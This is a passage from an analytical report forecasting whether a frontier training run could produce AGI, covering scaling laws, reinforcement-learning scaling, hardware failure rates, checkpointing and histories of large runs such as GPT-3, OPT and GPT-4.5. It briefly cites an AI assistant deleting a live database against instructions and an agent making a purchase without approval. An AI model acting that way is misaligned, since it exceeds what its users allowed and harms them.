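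Schaeffer's argument probably explains many of the jumps on standard tests, but it helps less with forecasting AGI. Marin's second step works because stronger models already exist and show how probabilities translate into scores, whereas there is no AGI to provide that information. Nor does anyone have a measure of progress towards running a year-long project that rises steadily while models still fail at it. Until someone finds one, forecasters won't be able to tell a real jump from one caused by scoring.

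### Does reinforcement learning scale predictably?

Pretraining now takes the smaller share of training compute, so a forecast for the whole system also has to cover reinforcement learning. The most thorough public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. They measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

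R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The ceiling matters because a recipe that leads early may have a lower ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start at 20% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 65% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, the first recipe leads by 35% to 29%. They are tied at 5,000 hours, and by 16,000 the second leads by 56% to 48%. A developer that compared them only at 1,000 hours would pick the worse recipe for any run longer than 5,000 hours.

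Khatri and colleagues found such differences. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The results followed the predicted curve closely.

So reinforcement learning can be predictable, but this result is much weaker than those for pretraining. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, compared with factors of 300 or 10,000 in pretraining. It also extended a run already in progress, rather than predicting a large model from small ones. The whole run used less than a thousandth of the estimated chip time for GPT-6 Astra.

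The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, performance on these problems kept improving after scores on other tests had stalled, so a forecast can be correct on familiar problems even if the model fails to generalise. Tasks that involve many rounds of action matter most for AGI, but Khatri and colleagues leave them to future work. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that reinforcement learning is harder to forecast, since their best score was 0.43 on its reward curves and 0.66 on losses.

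### What a correct prediction tells a forecaster

A scaling law is almost no help in predicting whether a training run will finish, because it doesn't account for chip or software failures. Watching the loss curve helps more. A run that matches its reference curve 60% of the way through has probably avoided serious training faults so far, but the next restart could introduce one.

There is strong evidence that a full run will reach its predicted loss, provided the developer has tuned its pilot runs well and keeps the same recipe and data. If the $15 billion run projected for late 2028 had a pilot run 300 times smaller, as Delphi did, that pilot would cost about $50 million and use nearly three times as much compute as GPT-4. A leading developer could easily afford it. The forecast becomes less reliable if the full run includes a network design or data that the developer didn't test in the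 pilot runs.

Reaching the predicted loss barely changes the odds that a run will yield AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives the run an 80% chance of reaching that loss, and thinks the chance of AGI is 20% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of AGI is then 18%, and learning that the run reached the predicted loss raises it only to 20%. Successful post-training, followed by good results on long, realistic tasks, would be much stronger evidence.

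## What happened when developers first trained at a new scale

Scaling laws don't account for broken chips, software bugs or mistakes in the data. The best guide to those problems is what happened when developers trained a model much larger than any they had trained before. None of the runs below was an attempt to build AGI in one go, so they mainly show whether large runs finish and reach the predicted loss. They also show whether the model was as useful as its developer had hoped.

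### GPT-3: a mistake OpenAI couldn't afford to fix

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The researchers tried to filter out training text that also appeared in the planned tests, so that the model couldn't memorise the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a bug left some of this text in, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

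They measured the overlap's effect on the scores instead. Most scores hardly changed, and they omitted or asterisked the few that the overlap might have inflated. OpenAI therefore lost some test results to the bug but no training time. GPT-3's loss was also close to the trend from much smaller models, even though OpenAI had extended that trend by a factor of 100 in compute. The run succeeded in the first two senses, and the model was good enough to start a new line of products.

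OpenAI was lucky that the bug affected the tests more than the model. The same mistake could be more serious in a run meant to produce AGI, because the developer would rely on its tests to find out what it had built, and a model that had memorised the answers could look far more capable than it was.

### OPT-175B: two months of restarts

Meta set out to match GPT-3 with a model of the same size, called OPT-175B. Its largest previously released model of that type had 13 billion parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures on their 992 chips forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and they estimate more than 70 automatic ones. They also took over 100 computers out of service during that time.

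The training itself was also unstable. Several times the loss diverged, shooting up instead of continuing to fall. The engineers usually recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. They also tried a different method of updating the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

The run took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which the chips could have done in 34 days at the speed Zhang and colleagues report. It lasted about two months, so the cluster was making progress only a little over half the time. At that rate, a run that needs four months of uninterrupted training would take about seven months.

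OPT-175B finished training, roughly matching GPT-3 on 10 tasks and doing worse on three. Zhang and colleagues didn't give a forecast of its loss, so the run is better evidence about whether developers can complete training at a new scale than about whether they can predict the result.

Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a large model from 2022. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that the model's loss spiked about twenty times, although Google was already limiting the size of each update to prevent spikes. Each time, the engineers restarted from an earlier copy of the model and skipped some of the data that came next.

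### Llama 3 405B: more failures, much less delay

Two years after OPT, Meta described training a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, over 16 times as many chips as OPT used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were for maintenance or changes to the run, and the other 419 were the unplanned failures mentioned earlier. Meta traced about 78% of the failures to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and about 13% to software bugs.

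Yet better software had reduced most failures to short pauses. Engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, much like Microsoft's later run for MAI-Thinking-1. Llama 3's loss rarely spiked, and Meta never had to correct a divergence.

The larger cluster also caused problems that OPT's engineers don't mention. When thousands of chips paused or restarted together, the data centre's power demand fell or jumped by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Midday heat slowed training by 1% to 2%. Meta blamed six interruptions on silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

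Meta also changed the mix of training data during the run. It added more mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text, and cut material it now judged to be low quality. Such changes can improve a model, but they make it harder to say whether the run met its original forecast, which was made for a slightly different training recipe.

### Why larger clusters fail more often

Suppose each chip fails at a constant rate λ. The chance that one chip survives for t hours is e^(−λt), so the chance that all N chips survive is e^(−Nλt). The cluster therefore behaves like a single machine that fails N times as often, and the average time between failures is

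1 / (Nλ).

Doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the Llama 3 run to estimate that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, or six years. The run projected earlier for late 2028 would need 4.3 million H100s, so there would be a failure about every 42 seconds (50,000 hours / 4.3 million), or about 250,000 failures over four months.

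Other runs offer a rough check on this rate. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects failure counts for several clusters, including one called Acme. *BLOOM* (2022) and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describe two smaller open projects.

| Run or cluster | Chips | Failures expected at one per 50,000 chip-hours | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
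| BLOOM | 384 | 1.3 a week | 1 to 2 a week |
| K2 | 480 | 1.6 a week | Hardware problems almost every week |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 7 in two weeks | Over 40 in one two-week period |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | One every two days | One every one to two days |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 425 in 54 days | 419 in 54 days |

Llama 3 matches the expected number of interruptions because the expected rate comes from that run. BLOOM, K2 and Acme also fit well, even though their clusters used different chips and their developers counted failures differently. OPT-175B had about six times as many interruptions as expected in that fortnight, though some of these had causes other than hardware.

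*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory more carefully, using 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 chips in total. The theory agreed with the data for jobs of up to about 4,000 chips. A cluster of 4.3 million chips is a thousand times larger, so the 42-second figure is extrapolated far beyond that range.

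The formula also assumes that failures are random, but a defective computer can fail again and again. Kokolis and colleagues stress that restarting a job helps only if the operators can reliably find and remove such machines. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports that bad machines killed at least five large training jobs in two weeks at Argonne National Laboratory. Developers training at a new scale often use new hardware, which is especially risky because no one has found its weak points yet.

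### How developers recover from failures

The main protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue training. After a failure, the cluster reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Epoch AI writes the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + Nλt/2,

where c is the time needed to save a checkpoint and t is the time between saves. The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work, since an average failure comes halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when

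t = √(2c / (Nλ)).

Epoch AI estimates that each save took about 2.5 seconds when Llama 3 was trained. The best interval between saves was then about four minutes, and the run lost only 2.1% of its time. A cluster of 4.3 million chips with the same save time would have to save every 14 seconds and would still lose about 35% of its time.

Much of the time spent saving data goes to writing it to a separate storage system. Each chip can instead keep copies of other chips' data in its own spare memory. When a computer fails, a spare one replaces it and reads the missing data from a surviving copy. Google DeepMind has described using a similar method for its Gemini models. Epoch AI calculates that making four copies this way takes 0.32 seconds, which would reduce the loss on 4.3 million chips to about 12%.

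That figure still assumes a model the size of Llama 3, but a developer with millions of chips would train a much larger one. The amount of data to copy grows more slowly than the number of chips, so each chip has less to save. Epoch AI concludes that recovery from memory keeps hardware failures from being a practical limit on the size of training runs. A cluster of a million chips would also need only about 480 spare computers, less than half a percent of the total, if a replacement took a day.

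This is a convincing argument that there is no hard limit, but failures could still waste a lot of time. The formula leaves out restart time. If the cluster stops every 42 seconds and needs 10 seconds to restart, it loses about a quarter of the run. With the one-minute reload time of Foreman's team, such a run would be impossible.

Developers have two other ways to reduce the disruption from failures. Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so a cluster with the same computing power has fewer parts that can fail. Developers can also let groups of chips work partly independently, so that a failure stops one group instead of the whole cluster. OpenAI staff expect a run on ten million chips to work roughly like this. Neither approach protects against a fire or a long power cut, so developers still need to save occasional copies of the model in separate storage.

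### GPT-4.5: a successful run with a disappointing result

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-documented case of a frontier company struggling to train at a new scale. OpenAI staff discussed the run in a video, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* gives notes and quotations from it. The project took about two years and aimed for a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. It needed more chips than one cluster could supply, so OpenAI trained across several.

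The OpenAI team began planning and test runs about a year before the full training run. It started the full run with many problems unresolved because fixing them all first would have taken too long. Hardware failures were common at first and became much rarer as the engineers learned how the new machines behaved. Hundreds of people worked on the model, and one participant said it took almost all of OpenAI's effort.

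One bug in GPT-4.5's training run was particularly hard to find. The run had several faults that seemed unrelated, and when the team voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. All the faults came from a simple summing function in PyTorch, a software library that most AI developers use, and fixing it resolved them all. The training run used a part of the function's code that few other programs reach. The bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed it.

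The run finished, and staff said that scaling laws still held. The table compares the model with GPT-4o (OpenAI's previous general model) and o3-mini (a small reasoning model), using scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
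| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, and human testers preferred its answers 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. But o3-mini beat it on all three of these tests, and GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours, according to Fortune (2025).

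Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" (Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). He can be right even though the result was disappointing. Pretraining at a larger scale worked about as expected, but while OpenAI was preparing and carrying out the run, reinforcement learning became a much cheaper way to improve scores in mathematics and programming. A developer that fixes its recipe in 2027 for a system due at the end of 2028 also risks a better method emerging in the meantime, unless it can apply that method to the finished base model.

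### Llama 4 Behemoth: a delayed release

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. The model had nearly two trillion parameters, about five times as many as the largest Llama 3, though it used only 288 billion of them for each token. The following month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release from June to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify it.

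If that account is right, the main problem was the model's quality rather than the hardware. Behemoth and GPT-4.5 would both count as successes if

 finishing training were enough. They are more worrying for a forecast of AGI than OPT-175B, because engineers can fix a broken cluster in days, while a model that isn't good enough may need a new training method.

### Bugs that don't show up in the loss

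Some failures are obvious and therefore waste little computing time. According to Foreman, one failed attempt to train Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model used about 6,100 node-hours (a node is one computer in the cluster), or about 12 hours on the team's 512 nodes.

A less obvious bug in the same project lasted for more than 17,000 training steps. The loss curve looked reasonable, but when Foreman and colleagues tested the model on easy science questions, it scored about 27%, no better than guessing. The team had stored the parameters in a format with too few digits. Near 1.0, the format could only represent values about 0.008 apart. Each training update was about 0.000016, so the computer rounded it away, and one set of parameters had stayed at exactly 1.0 since early in the run. Most of the others trained normally because they started much closer to zero, where the format can represent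 smaller differences.

The team fixed this by storing the parameters more precisely, and scores on the science test then began to rise. The lesson for larger runs is to test a model's abilities regularly during training as well as watching its loss.

Another bug made the software report the wrong loss. At the start of training, a model that guesses at random among 256,128 possible tokens should have a loss of about ln(256,128) = 12.45. The software reported 1.07 because it had divided the true figure by 12. Training was going well, and the team caught the error because it had an earlier result to compare against. Without such a check, a developer could mistake a reporting error for a run that had beaten its forecast.

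### The largest runs of 2026

The largest training runs of 2026 are easier to judge by the models they produced than by how training went. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos each used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, according to the outside estimates given earlier. Both runs, and the one behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, produced working systems that did well in tests.

These are successes in the first sense, and they make it less likely that training at this scale is about to become unmanageable. They are weak evidence of success in the second sense, because outsiders can't tell from a good score what loss the developer had predicted, or from a finished model how many attempts it took. A company could abandon one run after two months, correct the recipe and release the model from the next run, and the public would not know about the first.

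### Failed runs seldom become public

Companies have little reason to publish a failure. It embarrasses them in front of investors, and the details could help a competitor avoid the same mistake. Even for successful runs, developers release complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) observes. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that most companies that report a model's carbon footprint leave out the earlier experiments, which can use ten times as many resources as the final run.

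Selective publication can greatly distort the record. Suppose developers make 20 first attempts at a new scale, of which 14 succeed and 6 fail. If they publish 12 of the successes and 1 of the failures, the published success rate is 92%, although the true rate is 70%. If a full run goes badly and the company starts again, it may also describe the first attempt as a pilot run in its final report, or leave it out.

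The bias partly runs the other way for technical problems. Much of the detail about crashes and unstable training comes from open projects such as BLOOM and Argonne's AuroraGPT, which often have less money and experience than the leading companies, so the record probably overstates how often frontier runs break down today. Disappointing models are the larger gap in the record, since a company can keep one private without explaining why.

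By late 2026, the lack of a release was no longer good evidence of a failed training run either, because Anthropic and OpenAI were also holding back some of their strongest models over safety concerns. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model was withheld because it was too weak to sell or too dangerous to release.

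## Could the first full training run produce AGI? The arguments for and against

Few people have publicly estimated the chance that a particular training run will yield AGI. Elon Musk did so in November 2025, when he gave Grok 5, then due in early 2026, about a 10% chance. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk planned to give it six trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 5 had not been released as of early December 2026.

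Musk has a product to promote, and his 10% may be only a guess. But it is a forecast of success in the third sense, a full training run that produces AGI.

### A first run follows a lot of practice

Before starting a full run, a developer has already tested the recipe in pilot runs and usually has a finished model that is not much smaller. Musk planned several releases before Grok 5, including Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.9. He thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable (IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026)). Grok 4.8 was to have 2.5 trillion parameters, so Grok 5, at six trillion, would be only 2.4 times its size.

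Recent full-size models are better evidence than pilot runs about the odds of AGI. If these models are already close to AGI, the next run only has to add what they lack. Lifland and colleagues think models will soon be that close. If the recent trend in AI's research taste continues in a straight line, there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further.

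A model can be close to AGI on average and still lack something essential. Suppose the latest model falls short in three areas, and the next run has a 60% chance of fixing each. If the three weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of fixing all three is 22%. If they share one cause, such as a lack of lasting memory, that chance could be as high as 60%. A forecaster therefore needs to know why the latest model fails as well as how often.

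### Complex software rarely works the first time

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets a higher bar for AGI than this report does, because it requires that the system also do physical work and cost no more than a person. Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in the online discussion of the paper that early AGIs would be "expensive and uneven, as all earliest versions of a technology are". An expensive system could still qualify as AGI under this report's definition, but a system with uneven abilities might not.

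Ordinary software supports this view. A large program has thousands of parts that must fit together, and one faulty part can stop the rest. Musk's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting their software for training, reinforcement learning and running models, and any such rewrite introduces new bugs.

Developers usually try new software on a smaller model first, and Musk's team used its new software to train Grok 4.8. Bugs also do less harm in training than in most programming. GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 both worked despite bugs that OpenAI found late, because a network can learn a great deal even when its data or arithmetic is slightly faulty.

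Because of that tolerance, a developer whose model falls just short of AGI may not know whether to look for a hidden bug or a new method.

### Does tuning count as part of the first try?

A disagreement about first attempts began in the discussion under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that methods from 2013 could do more or less anything current ones could, given "much more compute and fiddling". Sanders asked which method from 2013 could produce AGI.

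Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered with a thought experiment. A developer uses 10⁵⁰ FLOP to train an enormous model to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every game ever made. The developer then fine-tunes the model for whatever tasks it needs to do. Greenblatt gave this plan a 50% chance of producing AGI with 2013 methods and perhaps 80% with 2023 methods.

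Sanders asked whether those figures were for the first try, for ten tries or for a decade of trial and error. His own estimate for a first try, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, was 0.0%, even with 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Greenblatt replied that his figures were for a first try that followed preliminary experiments to choose the settings and included some repeated fine-tuning. He excluded only new research. He wrote that the "first try" condition, understood this way, made little difference.

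Part of this dispute is about what counts as a first try. Suppose a developer does 200 pilot runs, pretrains one full-size model and gets AGI from its third round of post-training. Someone who counts every experiment would say the developer failed more than 200 times. Greenblatt would call it a success on the first try. In this report, it also counts as one, because pilot runs are treated as preparation and post-training as part of the full run.

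Counting can't explain the whole gap between 0.0% and 80%, though. Greenblatt thought GPT-4 was already fairly general and that more compute made a large qualitative difference. He also saw a resemblance to people, who have big brains, learn to predict what they see and then practise achieving goals. Sanders thought it was clear that nobody yet had the algorithms or data for AGI.

Neither figure applies to a real training run, since 10⁵⁰ FLOP is about 10²³ times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt called the hardware physically impossible. A more useful figure from the same exchange is his estimate for GPT-5, which did not yet exist. He believed that AGI would follow once enough compute was available, yet he gave GPT-5 only about a 2% chance of being AGI.

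The exchange is also out of date on reinforcement learning. Greenblatt said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the last stages of training, contributed little to his plan. But reinforcement learning now takes most training compute, so a "first try" in 2028 could include a long series of separate attempts to improve the same base model.

### Post-training offers second chances

Those attempts are the basis of another argument for first-run success, which is that a developer can improve a disappointing base model without starting again. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better pretrained base than earlier models. If so, most of its improvement came from later training. Anthropic's gains between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss, also suggest that later training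 can improve a model without a better base.

These cases show that post-training can greatly improve a sound base model, but not that it can fix a flawed one. A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. Suppose a developer lets a model try each task 64 times. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a 96% chance of at least one success to learn from, while a weaker one that succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 has only a 6% chance.

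Developers can work around this by starting with easier versions of a task or showing the model worked examples. Both are harder when nobody knows how to divide the work into easy steps or score it. Post-training is therefore more likely to make up for a base model's weakness at mathematics or programming than for a lack of judgement about long projects.

### Small gains in reliability can produce large jumps

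The ten-step project described earlier is an example of a general rule. If a system gets each step right with probability p and nothing catches its errors, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is less than one percentage point, which many people would take as a sign that progress had stalled.

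Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that a system completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the length of task a system can handle is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate. A training run that cut errors tenfold could therefore turn a system that usually fails at long projects into one that usually completes them.

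The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to test how models actually perform over many steps. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its trials.

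The models made mistakes more often as they went along, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. Making a model larger did not remove this effect, but training it to reason before answering did. In a harder version that put all the steps into one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and the next best model 432. A large jump is therefore possible, but this one came from a new kind of training as well as from scale.

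Real tasks do not follow the formula closely either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Their average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to about 34%. One model, Qwen3 30B, scored 22%, below the 33% the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

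Even the basic pattern of failures is hard to interpret. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, but he has since concluded that the chance falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the chance appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98% reliable on the other half. It completes 52% of tasks with 100 steps and 42% of those with 200, whereas a single constant failure rate across all tasks would imply 27% for the longer ones. The agent seems to grow more reliable as tasks go on because it fails most of the hard ones early, leaving mostly easy ones.

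Recovering from mistakes may matter more than avoiding them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. It also sets out a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the task. If the agent never corrects its errors, it gets through 100 steps 11% of the time. This rises to 44% if it has a 10% chance per step of correcting an error, and to 77% if it has a 50% chance. A training run could therefore greatly improve a model's success on long tasks by teaching it to recover, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

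The record of real models is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It measured qualities that an average score doesn't show, such as whether an agent gives the same result each time and how well it can predict its own failures. One agent might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 80%, but the first scores 0.36 out of 1 for consistency and the second scores 1.

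Those results do not rule out a jump in performance on long tasks, because none of them measures the error rate per step, but they are evidence against assuming that the next run will bring one. The arithmetic shows that a jump could happen with little warning from short tests, but a forecaster still needs a reason to expect the error rate to fall tenfold in one generation.

### Small models can't show an ability they lack

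If an ability appears only in very large models, a developer can't use pilot runs to compare recipes for producing it. Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows a mild form of this problem. Most of their models did equally well on a single step, so a developer that tested only single steps would have missed the advantage of the larger models, which appeared over many turns.

In that case the solution is a longer test, which is easy when the task is adding numbers. Nobody has an equally easy way to test whether a model can run a project for a year. The developer can learn more from its latest full-size model, which is far closer to the planned system than any pilot run. That helps if AGI needs only stronger versions of existing abilities. But if it needs something new, such as a way to keep learning after training, the older models won't have it, and the first full run may be the developer's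 first real chance to test it.

### Some faults appear only in use

Sanders used self-driving cars to argue that training alone is not enough. A computer can learn the board game Go quickly because it can simulate the game perfectly and score every result. It can't simulate roads as well, and finding out which actions cause accidents is expensive, so companies had to drive fleets of cars millions of miles.

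A commenter objected that teenagers learn to drive quickly only because they have already spent years learning to recognise objects, and that training a driving network probably takes less time than a teenager's lessons. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* answers that the slow part is putting the system to use, collecting data on its mistakes, retraining it and repeating the process, not the training run itself.

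AI agents doing office work have also failed in surprising ways. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. Both had seemed capable in internal assessments. Rare faults are hard to find by testing. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that a test of 500 tasks will miss it. A 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once requires about 3,000 tasks, which is impractical if each takes a month.

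AI companies do have an advantage over the early makers of self-driving cars. They already have models in use and can use records of those models' mistakes in the next training run. A system could also make an occasional serious mistake and still be AGI, since skilled people make them too. This objection therefore applies mainly to faults that are both common and new, such as those that appear only after an agent has worked on the same project for several months.

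### Earlier milestones took several generations

Capable chatbots and coding agents both came after years of weaker models. Even Microsoft, which could learn from others, went through five generations before it announced its first large reasoning model. On this evidence, a developer should expect its first attempt at AGI to fall short too.

The objection treats the first run at a new size as if it were a first-generation system. A run in 2028 would build on ten years of language models. The history does support a low chance of AGI for any particular generation. But if AGI is five generations away, the first four will fall short and the fifth could still succeed on its first full run.

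Developers also rarely repeat a run at the same size once it has produced a usable model. They usually move on to a larger run or do more post-training. One can therefore believe both that the next full run will probably fail to produce AGI and that AGI, when it comes, will probably come from the first run at its size. The main exception would be a model like o1, which needed no new pretraining.

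### Does a short timeline need first-run success?

A forecast depends on the first full training run producing AGI if it names a single model, as Musk's did, or leaves no time for a second attempt, as a deadline of December 2028 probably would. With a deadline of the end of 2029, a later run could succeed instead. A developer that could afford it could complete three to six repeated runs in the next three years, at six to ten months each. Five developers making four attempts each would make 20 in total.

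How much extra attempts help depends on why a run might fail. Two forecasters might both give the first run a 10% chance of success. One treats the runs as independent, each with a 10% chance. The other thinks there is a 50% chance that the recipe can never work, and that each run has a 20% chance of succeeding if it can.

| Assumption | First run | At least one success in 4 runs | At least one success in 20 runs |
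|---|---|---|---|
| Every run has an independent 10% chance | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| 50% chance that the recipe can never work, otherwise 20% per run | 10% | 30% | 49% |

The top row comes from 1 − 0.9ⁿ and the bottom row from 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), where n is the number of runs. The forecasters nearly agree on the chance of success within four runs but differ by 39 percentage points on the chance within 20. The doubtful forecaster's figure can't rise above 50% because that forecaster sees a 50% chance that the recipe can't work, in which case more runs wouldn't help.

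They should also react differently to failure. After four failed runs, the forecaster who treats runs as independent still gives the next one a 10% chance. The doubtful forecaster is now 71% sure that the recipe can't work, and gives the next run about 6%.

Real attempts are probably more like the bottom row than the top one, because the leading developers use similar methods. If language models can't become AGI, 20 runs at five companies will all fail for the same reason. Developers also can't use the results of one attempt to plan another made at the same time. In April, Musk said that his company was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5.

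The bottom row is too pessimistic in one way, since it assumes that nobody changes a recipe that keeps failing. Developers normally improve the recipe and enlarge the run, so the odds can rise after a failure. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need any number of further generations from one to ten. The first run again has a 10% chance, but if three runs fail, the fourth has a one in seven chance. The chance of success within four runs is 40%. This calculation assumes that AGI is certain to be at most ten generations away, which sceptics dispute.

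A low chance that the first run succeeds is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of AGI by the end of 2029. Doubt that any version of current methods can work is a much stronger objection, because it applies to every attempt.

### Why a first-run success would leave little time to prepare

If a developer built AGI on its fourth attempt, it would have had 18 to 30 extra months and three similar systems to study. It could have used them to learn how such systems misbehave, build better tests and protect the model from theft. Governments would also have had more time to respond. If the first attempt succeeded, the developer might not realize it had AGI until post-training or final testing, and the chips that trained the system could then run a very large number of copies.

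Lifland and colleagues think companies are unprepared even for an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. They think developers are not on track to align one, which means making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe and might steal the model itself. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a developer could not arrange either in the last few weeks of testing.

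The amount of warning would depend on why the first run succeeded. If earlier models had come close to AGI, companies could have practised safety measures on them. If the run succeeded because of a jump in reliability, there would be much less warning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about one 1,000-step project in 23,000, while at 99.9% it completes more than a third of them. Anyone who waited for success on long projects before preparing would see almost none until the new model arrived. Error rates on individual steps, and how often a model recovers from its mistakes, would give an earlier signal.

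## Combining the steps into a probability and comparing it with published forecasts

The simplest way to combine the answers on compute, methods, readiness and training runs is to give each a probability and multiply. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. With made-up but plausible values, the chance of AGI before the end of 2029 looks like this:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed |
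|---|---|
| Some developer can get enough compute | 0.9 |
| Known methods, or new ones found in time, are enough | 0.5 |
| The developer is ready to use them | 0.8 |
| A full training run succeeds in time | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.18 |

The probability for the last step is roughly what three independent attempts would give if each had a 20% chance of success, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The 20% assumes that the recipe can work, so a forecaster who lowered it because the recipe might not work would count the doubt about methods twice.

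Lowering or raising every value by 0.1 changes the result from 18% to 9% or 32%. Nobody can judge such probabilities to within 0.1, so the method can't be used to distinguish 18% from 25%. It is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Being certain about compute would raise the total only to 20%, but raising the value for methods from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it to 29%.

### How multiplying goes wrong

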